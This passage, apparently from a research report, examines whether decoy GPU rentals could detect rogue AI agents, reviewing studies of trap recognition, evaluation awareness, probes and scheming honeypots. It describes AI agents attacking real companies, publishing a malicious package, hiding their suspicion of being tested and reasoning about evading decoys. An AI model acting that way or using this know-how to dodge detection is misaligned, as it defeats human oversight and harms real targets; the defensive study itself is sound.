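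hrbrmstr prefers another explanation, that a built-in need for "rewards" makes these systems bad at resisting bait. The experiment doesn't separate the two. One way to do so would be to run the same displays again and tell the models that touching a trap ends the attack. If they then avoided the traps they named, the original gap would have come from the instructions. If they went on taking them, it would be a real weakness in how models turn a judgment into an action.

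The setting may matter. According to hrbrmstr, AI attackers succeeded far less often when the security company Tracebit told them decoys might be present. Prinos and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with their own result and don't know whether the difference comes from the environment, the prompts or the types of decoy. The models in their study were already looking for traps, so awareness that traps might exist can't fully explain the difference.

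Another reason for caution is that Horizon3.ai sells security products and the white paper is aimed at the executives who buy them. It advises them to plant obvious bait everywhere because canaries "fire even on frontier models". The basic counts are probably sound, and the human baseline comes from independent researchers who published their data. But the broader claim that decoys will reliably catch an AI attacker goes well beyond what a questionnaire can support.

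### An agent that did not need the bait

A test with working agents found the opposite behavior. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave small models a tool for sending requests to a mock web service and let them work over many steps. The service held invented records, and an agent needed a key to export them. Ghifiardi, an independent researcher, ran the models on local hardware and tested no commercial models.

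In the first study, a debugging page leaked the real key. Ghifiardi placed decoys elsewhere on the service, including a fake internal service and a backup file that contained a canary key. In one version, the fake service returned endless pages to waste an intruder's time. A model with 9.7 billion parameters, small by current standards, ignored the decoys in both versions. It read the real key from the debugging page and exported the records in six requests.

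There was only one session for each version, so the result is a counterexample but doesn't show how often agents behave this way. Ghifiardi explains the behavior by saying that an agent with a working route has no reason to explore. The agent may also not have noticed the decoys, since it never requested any of them, and nothing suggests that it suspected them.

Ghifiardi then moved the bait to where the agent would have to look. The second study used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in 60 sessions, 20 under each of three conditions:

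| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the agent used the canary and lost access |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | None |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | None |
| Gives out a canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

In the one session without an alert, the agent read the page with the canary key, tried a key the service didn't recognize, and then wandered until its turns ran out. This was a mistake, so the missing alert isn't evidence of caution.

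Removing the leak provided all of the protection for the records. The canary made it possible to identify the attacker and cut it off. Ghifiardi makes this distinction the central result, and it was visible only because one condition had the repair without the decoy. Zero exports in 20 sessions is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%.

The 19 alerts are weak evidence of how a capable agent would behave. Ghifiardi had told the model which pages to examine and which request would export the records, and had switched off its extended reasoning. The model had little opportunity to become suspicious, and no other key to use if it did. The study does establish that whether an agent uses bait depends heavily on the alternatives available. In a later trial, the 9.7-billion-parameter model that had ignored the optional decoys also faced a canary key in place of the leak, and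 three of five attacking agents used the key. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed, but the model was the same.

This is a problem for bait compute offers. Ghifiardi controlled the whole service, so he could replace the real key with a fake one. A defender with a decoy GPU rental can't remove the other sellers, so an agent that finds a suitable real offer first doesn't have to look at the decoy, just as agents didn't have to look at the backup file in the first study. A cloud company has more control over its own platform and might be able to put bait where an intruder has to look, though nobody appears to have tested this with compute.

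### Legitimate agents that take bait

False positives can come from legitimate AI agents as well as from people. Ghifiardi ran four trials in which a group of attacking agents shared the service with one legitimate agent. In the trial that used the 4-billion-parameter model, the legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but still visited the debugging page, chose the key it found there over its own, and lost its access along with the attackers.

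In another trial, with the larger model, the legitimate agent saw the bait and didn't use it, but it never exported any records either. In a third, the agent ran out of time. The fourth used scripted agents with no model. Only one of the three model-driven agents took the bait. That sample is too small to estimate a false positive rate, and a larger model might have kept to the key it was given. Still, the agent that took the bait shows that this can happen while an agent is trying to do exactly what its owner asked.

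An authorized agent seems more likely to make this mistake with a compute offer than with a stray key. If its owner tells it only to find the cheapest machine for a job, the agent may choose the decoy because it followed that instruction well.

SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, from a group that monitors internet attacks, describes a real incident from August 2026 involving a honeypot that imitated the interface of a language model. Someone found the honeypot and added it to a service offering "free" access to models. A genuine coding agent then connected and sent it the agent's session history, the contents of its working folders and a list of its tools. Free model access is a form of free compute, so this is about the closest published case to an agent accepting a bait compute offer. The agent, or whoever configured it, had no way of knowing that the service led to a honeypot.

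A third party can resell a decoy, so the customers in the operator's log may never have seen the original offer. If they didn't see it, their behavior is not evidence of how they would have judged it. The log may also fill up with the private work of people who did nothing wrong.

Ghifiardi recommends treating a triggered canary as strong but inconclusive evidence, and responding with narrow, easily reversed measures. His system blocked only the client that triggered the canary, for 15 minutes. In a separate check on a cloud server, the block took effect about 0.3 seconds after a decoy login began, and a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. For a decoy rental, the equivalent might be to pause the machine and ask the customer to explain the job. A student could answer in a minute, but a rogue agent might also give a plausible answer.

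### Reasons for leaving bait and for taking it

An alert, or the lack of one, can have several causes, and they call for different changes to the bait.

| What the agent does | Possible reason | Nearest evidence | What might change the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the bait | It suspects a decoy | Models flagged about a fifth of the traps they had named | A more convincing decoy |
| Leaves the bait | It has no need of it | A model with the real key ignored every decoy | Loss of the easier source |
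| Leaves the bait | It never sees it | Possibly the same session | Different placement |
| Takes the bait | It suspects nothing | Llama 4 Maverick, in most of the traps it took | Knowledge of how decoys work |
| Takes the bait | It is suspicious, but the suspicion has no effect | The model that marked passwords.txt | A cost for being caught, or new instructions |
| Takes the bait | It judges the risk worth taking | Perhaps Claude Opus 4.7's "worth probing" | A change in the stakes |

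More convincing bait addresses only the first of these reasons for an empty log. It won't help a defender if rogue agents already have computing power, as ROME did, or look for it elsewhere.

The last two reasons are the hardest to separate, because in both cases the agent suspects a decoy and takes it anyway. But an agent that was gambling would stop when the likely loss exceeded the likely gain, while one whose suspicion has no effect on its behavior would keep taking bait however severe the consequences. The OpenAI model in the wallet case seems more likely to have been gambling, since it weighed the spending before going ahead.

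Researchers could separate most of these causes in a laboratory with simulated compute sellers. They would confirm that each agent had seen the offer, then vary whether it already had enough compute and whether accepting a decoy would end its run. They would also read its reasoning to see whether it had become suspicious before it chose. Ghifiardi varied what was available to the agent, and Prinos and colleagues recorded the agent's suspicion, but neither experiment did both, and neither made being caught matter to the agent's choice.

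## What models' awareness of tests says about awareness of bait

To find out whether an agent avoided a decoy out of suspicion, researchers need a way to measure suspicion. The best-developed methods come from work on evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to say, that it is being tested. AI companies study it because test results are misleading if a model behaves well only when it notices the test. Evaluation awareness is relevant to bait because a bait offer is also set up to see what an agent will do.

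Current models are good at telling tests from ordinary use when asked, but in ordinary use they almost never raise the subject themselves. A bait offer falls between a test and ordinary use because it is set up like a test but placed in the real world, and nobody asks the agent about it.

### Asking the model

The simplest method is to show a model the transcript of an interaction and ask whether it came from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The transcripts included chats and sessions in which an agent used tools. Wording that works well for one model can fail with another, so they chose up to five questions for each model from a pool of 20. A transcript's score was the share of those questions to which the model answered "test".

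They summarized each model's performance with a measure called AUROC. If $S_t$ is the score of a randomly chosen test transcript and $S_d$ the score of a randomly chosen transcript from real use, then

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_t > S_d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_t = S_d).$$

This is the chance that the test gets the higher score, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

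The answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. When asked about the motive behind a set of coding and office tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never chose "test", and its average scores were 0.05 or less. When asked where the same transcripts came from, it scored them above 0.89. Similarly, an agent might see a GPU offer as a working rental and also suspect that somebody built it as a lure, depending on which question it considered.

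Some of the scores also reflected writing style. Every model judged transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use, and the identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores. A bait offer could seem more or less genuine for similarly irrelevant reasons.

Li and colleagues treat these results as an upper bound, since a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the question doesn't itself create suspicion. AUROC partly controls for that because it depends only on how the scores rank, which wouldn't change if the question raised every score equally. The upper bound also assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. If a model hid its suspicions, it would score too low and the result would no longer be an upper bound.

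Li and colleagues trace this recent research to an anecdote from 2024, in which Claude 3 Opus guessed during a task that somebody had planted a sentence as a joke or to see whether it was paying attention. In 2025, Needham and colleagues built a benchmark from 1,000 transcripts and reported an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents using tools. The two benchmarks use different transcripts, so comparing their scores wouldn't measure how much models have improved. But the score for agents is a reason not to assume that a working agent would be less perceptive than a chatbot.

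### What models say unasked

Researchers can also search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, usually by having a second model read it. This avoids suggesting to the model that it is being tested, but it misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied both methods to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They compared its behavior in several kinds of test with its behavior in real ChatGPT conversations. They also counted instances of "metagaming", reasoning about how the model is being overseen.

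| | Tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, says it is a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning says it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8%, in alignment tests | 0.018% |
| The model's reasoning shows metagaming | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The tests were easy to recognize. The copies that judged them mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. A GPU rental site would have no such signs. Many of the false alarms in real conversations were understandable, because the users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

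The 0.018% figure means that GPT-5.2 raised the possibility of an alignment test in about one real conversation in 5,600. This seems to offer defenders only limited reassurance that an agent would rarely suspect a decoy, because most ChatGPT conversations contain nothing that suggests a test, whereas an anonymous seller's offer of cheap computing power might. The sample also excluded the company's coding agent and programs that use its models directly.

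A model's silence about being tested is also becoming harder to interpret. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which the AI Security Institute compared two versions of Claude. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of cases in which the model mentioned a test without being asked fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

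The same problem affects experiments on bait. In the questionnaire by Prinos and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick mentioned a trap in only 10% of its reasoning, which looked like a failure to notice. In some of the remaining cases, the model may have suspected a trap without saying so.

### Looking inside the model

A third method examines a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, rather than its words. Researchers use a simple formula called a probe to try to detect one property from these numbers, such as whether the model is treating a prompt as a test. In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues used probes to find signs of evaluation awareness in an open model from Meta, and others have since extended the method.

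Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. They began with 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. If $a_i^{\text{real}}$ and $a_i^{\text{test}}$ are the activations for pair $i$, the average difference is

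$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a_i^{\text{real}} - a_i^{\text{test}}\right).$$

The probe scores a new prompt by how far the model's activations point in the direction of $v$. A high score means the model's internal state resembles its state when talking to a real user. Heidari and colleagues then checked whether the scores separated real chats from the questions in an honesty test.

The probes did so in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, or stage of processing. Reporting the best layer makes the result look stronger, because some layers did worse than chance. A control with random probes showed that not just any direction would work, but it doesn't rule out that the probes were partly responding to the difference in style between casual chats and test questions.

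At least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty questions showed no sign of awareness of being tested. The probe's score barely predicted which answers would mention a test. Its rank correlation with those mentions was below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was lower than the correlation for a random direction. Yet when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations of four models toward the "test" side, the models' answers discussed being tested more. So a model can contain information about its situation without using it in its reasoning.

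A probe for unspoken awareness is hard to check because nobody knows what the model noticed. To address this, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it judged that it was being tested, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations before it appeared, using three kinds of tools not built to recognize it.

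None of the three tools was reliable. The best version of each had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts, and all three were close to guessing on one set. The trained model printed the sign on nearly every multiple-choice exam question but almost never when it acted as an agent, even when its instructions said it was being evaluated. Its training apparently did not carry over to the agent scenarios, which are the most similar to an agent meeting a bait offer.

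Probes could still help in a laboratory study of bait, where researchers can run an open-weight model and inspect its internals. They are of little use to a defender on the open internet, who sees the customer's payments and commands but not the model sending them.

### Strange surroundings and strange tasks

A model can recognize a test because the surroundings look fake or because the task itself is suspicious. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, from the AI Security Institute. They tested four models from 2025, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model worked as a research assistant in a simulated deployment at an AI company, while another model played the users and supplied the results of the assistant's commands.

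Souly and colleagues copied the tools and usual behavior of Claude Code, a coding assistant, to make their simulation convincing, then ran ordinary tasks based on their own staff's work in it. When shown a simulated transcript and a real one and asked which was the test, most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

The results changed when the task gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research. The simulation was the same, but every model in the comparison could now tell its transcripts from real ones. In their explanations, the models often mentioned that the situation was unusually sensitive and the stakes unusually high.

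Some models also raised the possibility of a test without being asked. Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures include passing or hypothetical remarks, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute couldn't read its full reasoning. The institute found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models.

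OpenAI's work also suggests that convincing surroundings can be built. Williams and colleagues used one model to imitate the results of an agent's commands and asked another to tell the imitation from a real session. At first the imitation passed as real 11.6% of the time. After they gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code, past command results and read-only access to network services, it passed 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the other model were guessing.

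A defender with a bait offer has an easier job in this respect, because the site can rent out working GPUs and take real payments. But an agent could still recognize the bait from the offer itself if only a rogue agent would want it, just as models can recognize some tests from the task alone. If the results from sabotage tests carry over, better web design would not remove this kind of suspicion.

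Souly and colleagues add that suspicion caused by the task does less harm to a test if the same tasks occur in real use, because the model would be suspicious there too. By the same reasoning, a no-questions GPU rental works better as bait if many genuine sellers offer similar terms, because an agent that avoided the decoy for its odd terms would have to avoid those sellers as well. If no genuine seller does, the agent loses nothing by staying away.

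### What a model thinks the trap is for

A model that realizes a situation was staged still has to work out why. Researchers at Google DeepMind studied how Gemini models behaved in three published tests that tempt a model to cheat, falsify data or blackmail someone. The researchers had found that, contrary to a common assumption, models don't always behave better when they notice that a scene is artificial, and they chose these three partly because the tests show this clearly. When Gemini noticed, it behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall, and the rate depended on what it thought the scene was.

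| What Gemini took the scene for | Unethical actions | A comparable belief about a bait offer |
|---|---|---|
| A trap or an attempt to manipulate it | Avoided | A defender wants to catch rogue agents |
| A safety test | Fewer than usual | A company is checking how the agent behaves |
| A puzzle or a test of ability | More than usual | Finding compute is part of the challenge |
| A simulation or role-play | More than usual | Neither the seller nor the money is real |

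The last column is an inference, since none of the tests involved a bait offer. The results show only that the beliefs and the behavior occurred together, and the researchers don't claim that one caused the other. Gemini was also sometimes inconsistent. In one case, it called the task a classic test of AI ethics but then manipulated the data, praising the task as a clever puzzle.

Still, the distinction matters for any experiment that counts how often agents "recognize" bait. Two agents may both notice that an offer is arranged but do opposite things, if one thinks a security team is watching and the other thinks it is playing a game. This may partly explain the recognition-action gap, because a questionnaire about which lines to attack looks a lot like a puzzle.

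Another team at the company built "scheming honeypots", where scheming means covertly working against the people in charge. Each honeypot is a coding task in the company's real alignment research code, and it gives a misaligned model an opportunity that an ordinary model would have no reason to take. In one, the model reviews a series of changes that includes an upgrade to the system for detecting scheming. A model that wanted to avoid detection could find an excuse to reverse the upgrade.

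The team planted no weaknesses in the code, so the models had no fake object to identify. It tested three Gemini models, sometimes after giving them a hidden goal. It concluded that current Gemini models don't appear to be coherently misaligned, although prompts could push them into sophisticated scheming.

Mentions of being tested were also rarer than in the UK institute's study. A team member thought this was partly because the code was real and partly because Gemini models are less inclined than Claude models to notice tests. But the team didn't ask the models to tell honeypots from ordinary work, and expected that the models would have recognized more honeypots if asked. The low rate of mentions is therefore weak evidence that the honeypots were convincing.

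Noticing a test had mixed effects here too. In the company's separate simulated audits, awareness usually made Gemini act more safely, but it sometimes misbehaved because it thought it was supposed to pass a test of deception. *AutoHoney*, which placed similar honeypots in four production codebases and gave models conflicting goals, found that awareness typically suppressed scheming.

A model doing its job has no reason to weaken a safety monitor, so an alert from one of these honeypots suggests misbehavior. An alert from a decoy GPU rental is harder to interpret, because an agent might rent GPUs as part of its job. A defender might get a clearer signal by monitoring a real resource that an agent has no legitimate reason to use, such as a company's spare cloud credit, than by setting up a decoy rental. The evidence for that idea comes only from coding tasks.

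### How far the results carry over to bait offers

A model that is good at spotting tests would plausibly also be good at spotting bait, because both require it to notice that something is too convenient and consider who might have arranged it. Gemini's reasoning in the tests above used the word "honeypot". If models get better at spotting tests with each generation, as the results of Li and colleagues suggest, it would be risky to assume that they won't also get better at spotting bait.

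Tests differ from bait mainly in how much has to be fake. In most tests the entire situation is artificial, and a single clue can expose all of it. An agent looking for compute is in the real world, where nearly every seller is genuine but one may be bait. Evidence that the internet is real doesn't help it judge a particular seller. However, it can compare sellers and look for outside evidence, which a model in a test often cannot do. Most models' training data also probably contains a great deal about AI tests and very little about bait compute offers.

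If decoys are rare, even an accurate agent could be wrong about most of the offers it flags. Suppose an agent judged GPU offers as accurately as GPT-5.2 judged transcripts in the measurements by Williams and colleagues, flagging 99% of decoys and 5.38% of genuine offers. Among 1,000 offers with one decoy, it would flag about 55, and all but one of those, or about 98%, would be genuine.

But the agent could drop all 55 and still have about 945 sellers left. It would avoid the decoy almost every time without being confident that it had found one. This is a problem for bait whenever an agent has plenty of alternatives, but less of a problem when the agent has only a handful of sellers to choose from, for example because it can't pass an identity check.

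The calculation assumes that the agent asks itself whether each offer is a decoy. If it wondered as rarely as GPT-5.2 did in real conversations, it would examine almost no offers and rarely use its ability to recognize decoys. Present agents probably fall between these extremes, but no measurement establishes where.

Agents seldom check sellers for signs of a trap unless told to, but one line in an agent's instructions or its own notes would make it check every seller. It is still unknown how well the agent would then judge a real GPU offer.

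### Real systems mistaken for tests

Models also make the opposite mistake and treat a real system as part of a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes three cases. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

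Three different models were involved, and they did not all believe the same thing.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the imaginary target. Each time, the model eventually recognized in its reasoning that the system was real, but this never made it stop. Anthropic explains this by saying the model assumed the real company was part of the challenge. Anthropic's detailed account describes that reasoning in only two of the runs, so the explanation is less certain for the other two.

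Claude Mythos 5 came closer to recognizing that its environment was real. While planning to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, it noted that this would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then decided that it was in a simulation, because it didn't recognize the organizations that vouched for the security of its connections and thought that a date in 2026 proved the setting was staged. The package ran on 15 real systems. When automated scanners installed it, the model assumed they were part of the exercise.

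The third model, which had not been released, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic sees a possible sign that newer models respond better, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. Anthropic was also investigating its own models, and was still discussing an outside review with the evaluation group METR when it published the account. The false instruction about internet access must have encouraged the models' mistake. A rogue agent outside a simulation would have less reason to make the same mistake.

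A more general problem is that a model's knowledge ends with its training data, so the present can look wrong to it. An agent might suspect an unfamiliar payment company or a new kind of GPU simply because it appeared after the agent was trained. The agent would then flag genuine sellers as well as decoys, and its suspicions would be less useful for telling them apart.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows that a model can be right about being tested and still harm a real target. According to *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which reproduced the incident with other models, OpenAI's agents recognized that they were in a well-known public security test. Agents in the reproduction also often concluded that they were being tested, most commonly on whether they would invent data when a task was impossible. One model, GLM 5.2, decided that its ability was being tested, which led it to try methods outside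 the permitted scope. The researchers doubt that such awareness is the main reason for the agents' behavior.

Part of the Mythos 5 incident comes close to a situation in which bait might work. To publish its package, the model needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It looked for a free phone service and found none, then tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number. Those failed too, and it eventually found an email provider that didn't require a phone number. A decoy offering a free number or a small payment could have looked useful to the model during that search.

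If Mythos 5 had taken such an offer, the defender would have caught an agent doing real damage. But the model thought that the whole internet was staged, so suspecting that the offer was staged too might not have deterred it. Its choice would therefore be weak evidence of what an agent does when it believes that the money, the seller and the risk of being caught are real.

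## What makes a decoy GPU rental or credit offer believable

Real sellers publish their prices and terms, so an agent that doubts a GPU offer can compare it with theirs. A defender can match most of what real sellers offer for a modest sum, because real GPUs can be rented by the hour. Attracting the right customers is harder. An offer meant for agents that can't identify themselves also appeals to people who don't want to, and the lack of identity checks could make a careful agent suspicious.

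### What a careful buyer would look for

| Part of the offer | What a careful buyer would expect | What it costs the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The market rate, or a discount with an explanation | The gap between what the defender pays and charges |
| History | Reviews and records older than the offer | Mostly time |
| Hardware | The advertised GPU at its normal speed | The rent on a real one |
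| Terms | A payment card, and more checks for scarce GPUs | Little money, but strict checks exclude the intended customers |
| Reason to exist | A business that plausibly has GPUs to spare | Little to invent, much more to support with outside evidence |
| Place | A site or marketplace where buyers already look | Fees, and the marketplace's consent |

These expectations are based on how people buy computing power, and an agent may check different things. No published experiment appears to have placed a decoy among GPU sellers and recorded which seller an AI agent chose.

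A seller's track record is the one part of a believable offer that a defender can't acquire quickly without a partner. If an established cloud company ran the bait on its own site, the offer would have the company's reputation from the first day. A defender working alone could run the decoy as an honest small rental business until it had a record of its own. Ordinary customers who responded to the decoy would help by leaving reviews. But they would be renting from a seller that exists to watch its customers, and the defender would owe them working machines and some care with their data.

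Normal GPU rental terms are stricter than the bait's. Akamai, a large cloud company, requires a valid credit card on the account, according to its German price page, *Preisgestaltung für Cloud GPU*. Customers can register for its smaller GPUs, which start at $0.52 an hour, but they have to request access to the most expensive ones. A bank has usually checked the person who holds a card, though the card is not an identity document.

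Where a decoy offer is listed affects who finds it and how much they trust it. Some rental sites are marketplaces, where many owners list machines under one brand. A decoy listed there would benefit from the brand's reputation, but the marketplace would probably control sign-up and payment, so the defender couldn't remove the checks at those steps. The defender would also have to get the marketplace's permission or deceive it.

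### A low price is a weak clue

Prices for the same chip vary so much that a cheap offer is not very suspicious. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) puts the hourly price of an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, at about $2 to $12. Most offers of a single GPU fall between $2 and $7, and interruptible capacity, which the provider can take back, sometimes costs less than $2. Narahari writes for Akash, which itself rents out H100s at $2.73 an hour.

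EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised price, from 36 listings by 34 providers, was $3.53. The two figures come from different data, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much buyers save by shopping around.

Discounts are common too. On 3 December 2026, the price tracker *Cloud GPU Rental Live* showed 82 offers, 24 of them at least 20% below their median price for the previous 90 days. If one offer in a thousand were a decoy and every decoy had a discount that large, seeing the discount would raise the probability of a decoy from 0.1% to only about 0.34%.

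Even an extremely low price may have an innocent explanation. The tracker listed an H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, at $0.50 an hour, 86% below its median. But it listed the same price for two different GPUs from the same provider, so the $0.50 may be a placeholder that no customer could get. An agent that treated every strange price as a trap would often be reacting to bad data.

A cheap, available GPU needs more explanation when supply is short. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes on-demand capacity as sold out across all GPU types in early 2026. The price of a one-year H100 contract had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rental prices had risen 35% since January and H200 prices 160%. A decoy still listed at its January price would have looked cheaper each month compared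 with the market.

Checking a quote is also becoming easier. In December 2026, S&P Global Energy announced daily reference prices for renting four Nvidia GPU models in the United States, with separate figures for on-demand and interruptible service. Only subscribers can see these prices, but an agent can also find free price trackers.

Real discounts often have a cause that outsiders can confirm. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* reports that SpaceX cut prices for small clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips by 20% to 35% while it looked for a tenant to replace Anthropic in another cluster. Although this comes from an analyst's report and the companies had not commented, a buyer could find the story without relying on the seller. A defender can easily claim to have spare GPUs, but a buyer who looked for confirmation would probably find only the defender's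 own website.

### What a few hours of real compute cost

A defender can supply working hardware by renting it from an ordinary provider and passing it on. Suppose each customer rents one H100 for four hours and the defender pays the October rate for completed rentals, $2.74 an hour. The GPU time then costs $10.96 per customer. Suppose also, with invented figures, that somebody who earns $60 an hour spends 15 minutes reading each customer's log. For a thousand customers, the costs are:

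| Hourly price to the customer | GPU time | Log reading | Customers pay | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $10,960 | $15,000 | $0 | $25,960 |
| $2.00 | $10,960 | $15,000 | $8,000 | $17,960 |
| $3.53, the advertised median | $10,960 | $15,000 | $14,120 | $11,840 |

Reading the logs costs more than the GPUs in every case. At the advertised median price, the defender makes a small profit on the GPU time. If one customer in a thousand is a rogue agent, the last column is roughly the cost per rogue customer. That figure excludes the website, legal advice and misuse prevention.

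The estimate assumes that the defender rents a GPU only when a customer arrives. Runpod, a GPU rental company, makes this possible by billing H100s by the second without a commitment, at $1.99 to $4.39 an hour depending on the version and type of service. The defender would need the provider's permission to resell the machine, and might find no H100s to rent in a market as tight as the one in early 2026. Keeping one H100 ready all year at $2.74 an hour would cost about $24,000.

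The defender also needs a believable way to end the rental. It could sell the GPU as interruptible, since real sellers of interruptible capacity also take machines back. The defender has a reason to keep the rental short, because a suspected rogue agent has a working GPU until the rental ends. A smaller GPU would give the agent less computing power and cost less, about $2 for four hours at Akamai's lowest price. However, an agent that needs to run a large model would have no use for a small GPU.

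### Cheap and anonymous

In the AI Security Institute's tests, models could rent a machine but failed the identity check, which is the main argument for bait without one. Leaving out the check attracts buyers who can't or won't identify themselves, including rogue agents but also criminals, people who care about privacy, and people without a suitable card. A low price instead attracts anyone who wants to save money, including authorized agents.

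An agent might also find a rental that is both cheap and anonymous harder to explain than one that is only cheap or only anonymous. A seller that accepts unidentified customers takes on more risk of fraud and abuse, and those customers have fewer places to go, so the seller has reason to charge more than others do.

So a defender might do better to skip the check and charge the market rate or slightly more. An agent that couldn't pass checks elsewhere would still have a reason to buy, while most bargain hunters would go to another seller. The higher price would also look more natural and recover more of the defender's costs. Nobody appears to have tried this, and the higher price could exclude a young rogue agent, which may have very little money.

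Charging more wouldn't exclude criminals, who will pay for anonymity. Criminals are also the hardest customers to tell apart from rogue agents, because both may hide their location, pay in cryptocurrency and run software they have no right to use. A defender who removed every student and small business from the log could still be left with many more human criminals than rogue agents.

### Why scam emails are only a partial guide

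A crude offer might seem to solve this problem by discouraging everyone except the intended target. Herley (2012), a researcher at Microsoft, made the best-known argument of this kind in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* Most people find an email about a fortune in West Africa ridiculous, and Herley argued that this helps the scammer. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but every reply leads to a long correspondence, which is wasted if the person becomes suspicious before paying. An absurd story discourages such people from replying.

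Herley treats the scammer's choice as a problem of false positives. Let $d$ be the share of people who would pay if the scammer pursued them, $G$ the net gain from each of them, and $C$ the loss on each person who wouldn't pay. Pursuing everybody is profitable only if

$$d > \frac{C}{G+C}.$$

If one person in a hundred would pay, targeting everyone is profitable only if the gain from each person who pays is more than 99 times the loss on each person who doesn't. Otherwise, the scammer has to pick out likely victims. In Herley's model, a tenfold fall in the share of people who would pay can reduce the number of victims found a thousandfold.

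A defender running a decoy rental is in the scammer's position, with rogue agents as the targets and ordinary customers as wasted effort. In the costing above, a customer who pays $2.00 an hour costs the defender $17.96 after the log has been read. If one customer in a thousand is a rogue agent, then by Herley's condition the decoy is worth running only if catching one is worth more than about $18,000. That seems modest for an early warning that such agents exist, but it doesn't count the loss of privacy for the other 999 customers.

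Herley also describes a circular problem that applies well to bait. A scammer learns what a likely victim looks like by finding many of them, but when victims are rare, the scammer can't find many without already knowing what they look like. Similarly, a defender who has never caught a rogue agent has no examples of how one behaves as a customer, so the defender has little idea which logs to read first.

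Using an implausible offer as a filter works less well for defenders than for scammers. An implausible story helps scammers because it selects gullible people, who are their targets. A defender is looking for rogue agents, but an implausible offer would select gullible customers of every kind. The questionnaire study by Prinos and colleagues suggests that models take obvious bait more often than people do, so a crude offer might raise the share of AI agents among the customers. But it wouldn't separate rogue agents from those shopping for their owners, and it could turn away the most careful rogue agents, which may be the most dangerous.

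Missed targets also matter more to a defender than to a scammer. Bitdefender's *The more ridiculous the Nigerian scam* quotes Herley's view that a less outlandish email would bring in more real victims but lower the overall profit. The scammer can accept missing some victims because each one is only lost income. A rogue agent that the bait misses may do serious harm, and a defender trying to estimate how many such agents exist would undercount them.

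Even for scams, Herley's argument lacks direct evidence. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he had no data on which emails succeed. Many of the Nigerian emails might come from beginners who copy an old format because it takes little effort and who rarely earn anything. Defenders should be just as careful about assuming that crude bait works as a filter, since its main appeal may be that it is easy to make.

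Bait would better separate rogue agents from other customers if it offered something that rogue agents need and most other customers don't. Omitting an identity check partly meets this requirement, but making the offer absurd doesn't.

### Free credits

Free credit makes a believable decoy because cloud companies give it away to recruit customers, though not all of them do so all the time. *Vultr vs RunPod* (gpu-cost.pages.dev, 2026) lists promotional credits for new accounts at Vultr but no standing free credit at Runpod. An agent would have much less reason to question a welcome credit than a cheap, anonymous rental.

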